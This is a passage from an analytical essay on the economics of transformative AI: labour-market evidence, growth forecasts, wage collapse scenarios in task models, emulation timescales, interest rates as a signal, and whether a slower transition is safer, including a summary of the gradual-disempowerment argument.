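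The evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment has not clearly fallen (Banque de France, *Generative AI*, 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). Young Canadians were also finding fewer jobs in occupations that AI hardly affects.

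The Canadian result is a reason for caution about the other two. Interest rates rose sharply in the same year that ChatGPT appeared, and employers who are nervous for any reason stop hiring beginners first. Still, a gap as large as 19% between young workers in exposed jobs and their peers is hard to dismiss. It is consistent with AI taking over the simpler parts of a job, which can reduce demand for beginners even while experienced people do well. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists, and that they earn more, because they do much else besides reading scans.

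### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a more systematic way to tell whether an explosion was coming. He asked whether information can replace ordinary inputs. If it can, then as computers get cheaper, firms should spend a growing share of their money on them, capital should earn a growing share of income, and productivity should grow faster. His tests suggested that a singularity was not near. Some trends were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that they would take a century or more to produce one.

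Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the tests, keeping three of the six signs in the 2021 version of Nordhaus's paper and adding others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. For each sign, the researchers simulated what might have happened after 2019 if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A value higher than 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one between 80% and 95% as mild evidence.

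In July 2026, two of the twelve indicators gave strong evidence of transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research. Both were rising long before modern AI, and because the indicators are compared with 2010, an old trend counts as evidence if it simply continues. Output, productivity and total energy use were neutral. The measure closest to the industrial feedback loop was also neutral. It traces spending on electronics back through every supplier to find the share that pays for machines rather than people. That share would reach 100% in a loop that needed no workers, but it has been flat or slightly falling.

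### What economists expect

Most economists expect growth to stay modest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 47% chance to moderate AI progress by 2030 and a 14% chance to a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Even in the rapid scenario, their median forecast for US economic growth was only 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). AI experts answered the same questions with 3.7% and 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

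These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the scenario. Growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the American economy about 25% larger by 2050. In the task model, with no one changing jobs, AI could achieve that by making a fifth of tasks free at σ = 0.5, or about two-fifths at σ = 0.3. Yet in the scenario, machines are better than people at most tasks by 2030, which leaves twenty years to put them to work. An economist could defend the forecasts with the strong assumption that law and habit would keep most of those machines idle in every large country until 2050. It seems more likely that many respondents took the growth they were used to and added a little.

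So far, the modest numbers fit Jones and Tonetti's slow case and the view of AI as a normal technology. They also fit Yudkowsky's expectation that growth will stay ordinary until very late, and Hanson's that a new growth mode will start too small to see. They count against the prediction that AI able to prove famous theorems would noticeably raise GDP within the year.

They can't do much more than that, because growth in the task model itself stays slow for a long time before it becomes fast. Suppose σ is 0.5, nobody changes jobs, and AI makes another 2% of the original tasks free every year.

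| Tasks left at the start of the year | Growth from automation that year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 4% | 100% |

For the first 25 years, growth stays between 2% and 4%, which would be hard to distinguish statistically from ordinary progress. Output doubles during the 49th year, although automation is no faster than in the first. If AI took over tasks ten times as quickly, the whole sequence would take five years.

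Jones and Tonetti found the same problem in their slower simulation. They ran it once with every task eventually automated, which ends in explosive growth, and once with 3% of tasks reserved for people forever, which ends in growth of about half a percent a year. The two paths were indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

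## What people and emulations would notice

If growth figures give little warning, most people would learn of a transition through its effects on their jobs, savings and governments. Their options depend on how long ordinary responses take, and those times hardly change. The figures here are typical for rich countries.

| Response | Usual time | In six months | In five years | In thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
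| Monthly pay | 1 month | 6 | 60 | 360 |
| Court case that goes to trial | 2–3 years | none | about 2 | 10 or more |
| Major law | about 3 years | none | 1 | about 10 |
| American presidential election | every 4 years | usually none | 1 or 2 | 7 or 8 |
| Electrician's apprenticeship | 4–5 years | none | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Raising a child | 18 years | none | none | 1 |

A change that took an afternoon would be over before any of these could begin, and perhaps a third of the world's people would sleep through it. Only arrangements made beforehand would matter, such as a night engineer's authority to disconnect a data centre. Many people might notice only some very strange news, because shops would still open the next morning with the same goods.

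Six months is long enough for governments to take emergency measures. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a $2 trillion relief law two weeks after the president declared an emergency over COVID-19, and the first payments reached bank accounts about two weeks later. Governments can close banks or ban exports that quickly too. But they can't hold a proper inquiry first, and courts would rule on whether the measures were legal too late to make a difference.

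In a five-year transition, a country could pass one major law and hold an election about it, but the law might fit the world of three years earlier. Someone starting an apprenticeship when the first office jobs disappeared would have to guess which trades robots would reach last, because they would not qualify until near the end of the transition.

Over decades, much of the adjustment could happen through retirement. If a career lasts 40 years, about 2.5% of the people in an occupation retire each year, so the occupation could halve in twenty years without dismissals. In five years, retirement would shrink it by only an eighth. Even slow change can hurt existing workers. Feigenbaum and Gross found that when AT&T replaced its telephone operators, young women entering work mostly found other jobs, but the existing operators were more likely to be in worse-paid work, or not working, a decade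 later.

### Eighty-three years in a month

All these times assume an observer who thinks at human speed. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says that emulations would typically run about 1,000 times faster than people. Such an emulation would experience a calendar month as about 83 years. If the economy doubled every month, the emulation would experience growth of less than 1% a year, slower than the growth of today's economy, which doubles in about 23 years.

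Hanson expects an emulation's useful career to last perhaps a subjective century, which is about five weeks by the calendar at 1,000 times human speed. Most emulations would instead be short-lived copies that worked for a few hours and then ended or retired. At the same speed, a four-hour job would take about 14 seconds.

Physical events would seem extremely slow to an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human. A parcel that arrived in 72 hours would seem to take more than eight years, and a factory built in three months would seem to take 250 years. A human supervisor who left at five and returned at nine the next morning would seem to be away for almost two years. If a message to another continent took a fifth of a second to get a reply, the emulation would experience a wait of more than three minutes. That delay is one reason for emulations to crowd into a few dense cities,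 as Hanson expects.

Emulations that retired would run more slowly to save money. At human speed, they would see the economy double every month, as people would, and might find the change bewildering. A working emulation could experience the same month as a lifetime of slow change. This assumes that emulations would experience time as the people they came from did. Nobody knows whether it makes sense to ask how fast the change would feel to other AI systems.

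### Riding the curve

Vinge told Orban that he first met Hans Moravec at an AI conference in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything Vinge said except the word "singularity", because he thought the change would be smooth and intelligible to anyone who took part in it, and he said he intended to "ride that curve".

In the 1998 mailing-list debate, Vinge accepted that someone who became more than human might see only a horizon that kept moving away, but he doubted that they would still be the same person. A child develops from an embryo, but hardly anyone would call the child an improved embryo. Moravec's answer also covers only the people who get the improvements. Vinge was uneasy about one part of society going through immense changes and moving away from the rest, although he thought, without explaining why, that its members would probably be kinder than most elites of the past.

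In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), expects whole classes of jobs to disappear. But he thinks living through the change will probably feel "impressive but manageable" to nearly everyone, because people stop being amazed very quickly. They marvel that a computer can write a good paragraph, and soon they wonder when it will write a good novel. He writes that progress always looks much steeper in advance than in hindsight.

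If the economy grows exponentially, it will be about 1,000 times as large ten doublings from now, and it was about a thousandth of its present size ten doublings ago, whether a doubling takes twenty years or a month. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the curve whether anyone will be able to keep up with the growth.

Altman is right that amazement wears off, but people also get used to wars and hyperinflation. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that people are used to AI mainly because they ignore most of it. They are busy, so they pick up one or two easy uses and don't notice the rest. Mowshowitz writes about AI for a living, and even he hadn't found time to work out everything the newest models could do. People can get by while ignoring a technology until an employer or a competitor starts using it.

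During the 1998 debate, Finney (1998) worried about "social shear". In physics, shear happens when forces push neighbouring layers of a material in opposite directions. Finney imagined ideas coming out of laboratories much faster than society could absorb them, with some people pushing ahead, some hanging back and some trying to hold society together. He added that such strain in materials often ends catastrophically.

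Hanson replied that there had always been far more ideas than anyone could put to use, and that the rate at which society absorbed change had long limited economic growth.

Hanson's point is a good reason to expect output to lag behind research, but the worry about groups remains. Suppose two regions start equally rich, and one grows at 30% a year and the other at 2%. After four years the first is more than two and a half times as rich as the second, and after ten years it is eleven times as rich. At the growth rates of the early Industrial Revolution, it took about a century for a gap of two and a half times to develop. Even that slower divergence helped a few industrial countries conquer much of the world.

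### Wages that rise and then collapse

Households would probably notice their pay first, and it could mislead them. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat wages as the result of a race between automation and investment. Automation takes tasks away from people. Investment makes the remaining tasks more valuable, because there are more machines whose work depends on them. People stay scarce, and wages stay above what a machine earns, as long as

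K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

where K is the amount of capital, L is the number of workers and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. Beyond that point there isn't enough human-only work for everyone. Some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and wages fall to what a machine would earn for the same work.

Korinek and Suh's simulations start with machines that can do 61% of tasks, 4.6 units of capital per worker, and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. The table applies their formula to these values and gives wages as a multiple of the starting wage.

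| Tasks machines can do | Same capital | Twice the capital | Ten times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 0.83 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 4.7 |
| 95% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

With ten times the capital, wages almost quintuple by the time machines can do 80% of tasks. By the time machines can do 99%, wages have fallen more than 90% from their peak, to about a third of their starting level. A worker at the 80% stage could therefore see the higher pay and conclude that the pessimists had been wrong about automation.

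Korinek and Suh simulate four paths. In the slowest, firms automate 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and both output and wages grow by about 2% a year indefinitely. If machines can do every task within twenty years, wages rise a little and then collapse before the last tasks are automated. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three, before someone who began an electrician's apprenticeship at the start would have finished it. On the fourth path, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks, but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages also collapse on this path and start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up, but by then many families would have sold their homes.

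The floor of 0.36 depends on the assumption that machines never get more productive. When the two economists let automation also speed up innovation, wages rose along with the returns to capital. Society could also keep wages growing, even when machines could do everything, by reserving enough jobs, such as priest and judge, for people.

Scarce resources make the outlook for wages worse. Korinek and Suh also modeled the slow path with a fixed supply of a resource such as minerals, whose owners receive a tenth of all income. Wages then peak after about ten years and reach the floor after 25, even though some work always remains that only people can do. Slow automation alone therefore doesn't protect wages if investment runs into a shortage of land or metals.

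### Owners and everyone else

In Hanson's forecast, income moves from people who work to people who own things. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the wealth of people who own real estate, or businesses that build or supply machines, would grow about as fast as the economy, and that interest rates would be similarly high. If the economy doubled every month, $1,000 invested in assets that kept pace with it would become about $4 million within a year. A family with a fixed-rate mortgage could pay it off almost immediately from modest investments. If the rate were variable and rose to 100% a month, the interest on a $300,000 loan would be $300,000 a month.

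Delays would be very expensive in such an economy. Someone who won back a stolen inheritance after two years in court, without interest, would get about one seventeen-millionth of what the money could have earned. A benefits office that took six months to approve a claim would be almost useless to anyone who had to borrow in the meantime.

In the MIT interview, Hanson says that all humans would have to retire quickly, although "collectively, humans are rich and get richer fast". But that wealth is unevenly distributed. The poorer half of American households own less than 3% of the country's household wealth, and many people elsewhere own almost nothing that would grow with an economy of machines. These people would lose their wages and have no pension to replace them.

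Because the change could happen within five years, Hanson proposes that everyone hold enough assets, or insurance, before it starts rather than wait for clear signs. Ordinary insurance works because only a few houses burn down in any one year. Here everyone would claim at once, so the insurer would have to own assets that became far more valuable in the same event, such as land or shares in the companies that make the machines. If those assets grew a thousandfold, $1,000 set aside for each person would pay out $1 million. Covering all 8 billion people would cost $8 trillion, or roughly 7% of one year's world output.

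The idea deserves to be better known, since the insurance is cheapest for people who think the event unlikely. But someone has to choose the right assets years in advance. The insurance also needs a trigger that nobody can dispute for long, perhaps a fall in the share of adults with jobs, because a two-year lawsuit could outlast the entire era. Emulations would also have to keep respecting the property of people who think a thousand times more slowly than they do.

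Some sceptics expect households to notice much less than this. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, forecasts a modest improvement for the median American up to 2035. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that American growth would settle above 3.5% a year, but between 2002 and 2024 it exceeded that rate only in 2004 and 2021. Kurzweil attributes the gap to free or very cheap services. A smartphone has far more computing power than a machine that cost $3.1 million in 1963, yet adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP. If AI's benefits also come mainly in this form, people will have better advice and entertainment but not much more money, and governments will have little extra income to tax.

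### Interest rates as an early sign

Bond markets might react years before output does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expecting transformative AI should raise the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 2036 has little reason to save now and a good reason to borrow, and if enough people think this way, the rate has to rise. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save either, so their fear should also raise the rate.

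The simplest version of the argument is

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption per person, ρ is how much people prefer to have things sooner, and σ measures how willing they are to move spending between years. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Nobody is certain of 30% growth, so the harder problem is working out how a chance of it would affect interest rates. Suppose investors see some chance that growth will jump from 1% to 30% five years from now. A bond's price is then an average of what its payment would be worth in each case, and a fixed payment is worth little to people who have become very rich. With the same values of ρ and σ, ten-year real rates are as follows.

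| Chance of explosive growth in five years | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 6.8% |
| Certain | 16.5% |

A fairly serious possibility therefore adds less than a percentage point to interest rates, which is easy to miss among everything else that moves them.

Chow and his co-authors tested the link using inflation-linked bonds, which give real rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. Across 89 countries, when professional forecasters raised their expectations of long-term growth by one percentage point, real rates typically rose by about half a point. On that estimate, 30% growth would mean real rates of about 17% instead of 31%.

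Expected growth and rates are connected, but changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. None of these countries expected growth close to 30%. The evidence on fear comes from individuals. People in Malawi saved more when a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

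Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, when long-term real rates were low. They suggested this was either because transformative AI was still decades away or because markets were badly underestimating it.

A third possibility is that people who expect a boom might save more. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth brings better goods as well as more of the old ones. A 60-year-old who expected a treatment for ageing in 2040 would want to have money then. Chow and his co-authors accept this exception and another for uncertainty. If AI might make someone either rich or unemployable, saving is a sensible precaution. PIMCO, a large bond investor, thinks such precautionary saving could lower interest rates for some years, even if AI later raises growth.

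Competition for wealth could have the opposite effect. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations (2025)* models an economy in which the households that own the most when powerful AI arrives get the most AI labour. Lenders give up part of that claim and want compensation, so one-year interest rates rise to 10–16% before the AI exists, far above today's real rates.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), the most direct test, found the opposite of what the simple formula predicts. It examined American bond yields around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. On the standard theory, investors had become slightly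 gloomier about growth or slightly less afraid of an extreme outcome. Yields may also have fallen because the gains went to wealthy people who save most of their income, or because AI made the government's debt look safer. The data can't separate these explanations.

Meanwhile, the general level of real interest rates has risen. The 10-year US real yield was 2.91% on 2 December, up from 1.6% at the end of 2022 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). In August, real borrowing costs across the major economies reached their highest level in more than a decade (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). The current US yield is close to the figure in the table's 10% row, but this is weak evidence that investors hold that belief, because other causes could easily produce the same yield.

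Strategists at the bank ING attribute only about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). AI's effect comes mostly from investors expecting faster growth. Inflation and government deficits matter more. Borrowing by AI companies also raises yields somewhat, whether or not their data centres recoup their cost. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) describes a study of 14 bond sales by five technology companies, in which ten-year yields rose about 0.04 percentage points more on announcement days than on other days.

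Real interest rates have moved in the direction that Chow and his co-authors predicted, but not far enough to show whether explosive growth is coming or the cause is just an expensive building boom. A real rate of 6% or 7%, without a crisis in government finances, would be much harder to explain by anything other than coming explosive growth.

### Is slower safer?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into a decade. Discoveries and political events come ten times as fast, but people think and deliberate at their usual speed. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Scientists go from discovering nuclear fission to testing a bomb in eight months. President Kennedy and his advisers have 31 hours, instead of 13 days, to argue over the Cuban missile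 crisis.

Kennedy's advisers initially favoured air strikes on Cuba, and the extra days gave them time to change their minds. If the century took a month instead of a decade, the crisis would last about 16 minutes. The thought experiment is persuasive about decisions like these, where a first reaction can be disastrous and irreversible, but less so about problems that AI could help people think through faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to use AI that way, but they warn that some decisions will come before the AI is good enough to help.

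Slower change would also delay benefits. The same compressed decade would include antibiotics, the polio vaccine and the eradication of smallpox. About 60 million people die each year, and a transition that brought better medicine ten years sooner could save many of them.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that people could lose control even if the transition is slow. They say economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, the people in charge have less reason to care what everyone else wants.

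Each step can look sensible at the time. A company replaces its staff because its competitors have done so. A government then collects most of its taxes from automated companies and listens to them more than to voters. The companies use their influence to get laws that favour more automation. AI also produces more of the news and entertainment that shape what people think they want. No machine has to rebel or hide anything, so there may never be a day when people see that they are losing control and decide to resist. By the time they object, they may no longer be able to strike, withhold taxes or refuse to fight.

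Rich countries already look after many people who do no paid work. Pensioners do well in most democracies because they vote and because they live among workers who expect to be old one day. The second reason wouldn't apply to a government whose income came from machines. Countries that live on oil are the nearest comparison, because their rulers can pay for an army without taxing many people. Several are harsh autocracies. Norway is a democracy, but it was already a stable one with strong unions long before it found oil in 1969.

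Norway's experience suggests that a slow transition can be safe if people secure their rights and their share of the income before governments stop needing them. Thirty years is enough time to do that, unlike an afternoon. But a slow transition also gives voters fewer shocks that would prompt them to act, and every year of delay could weaken their bargaining power.
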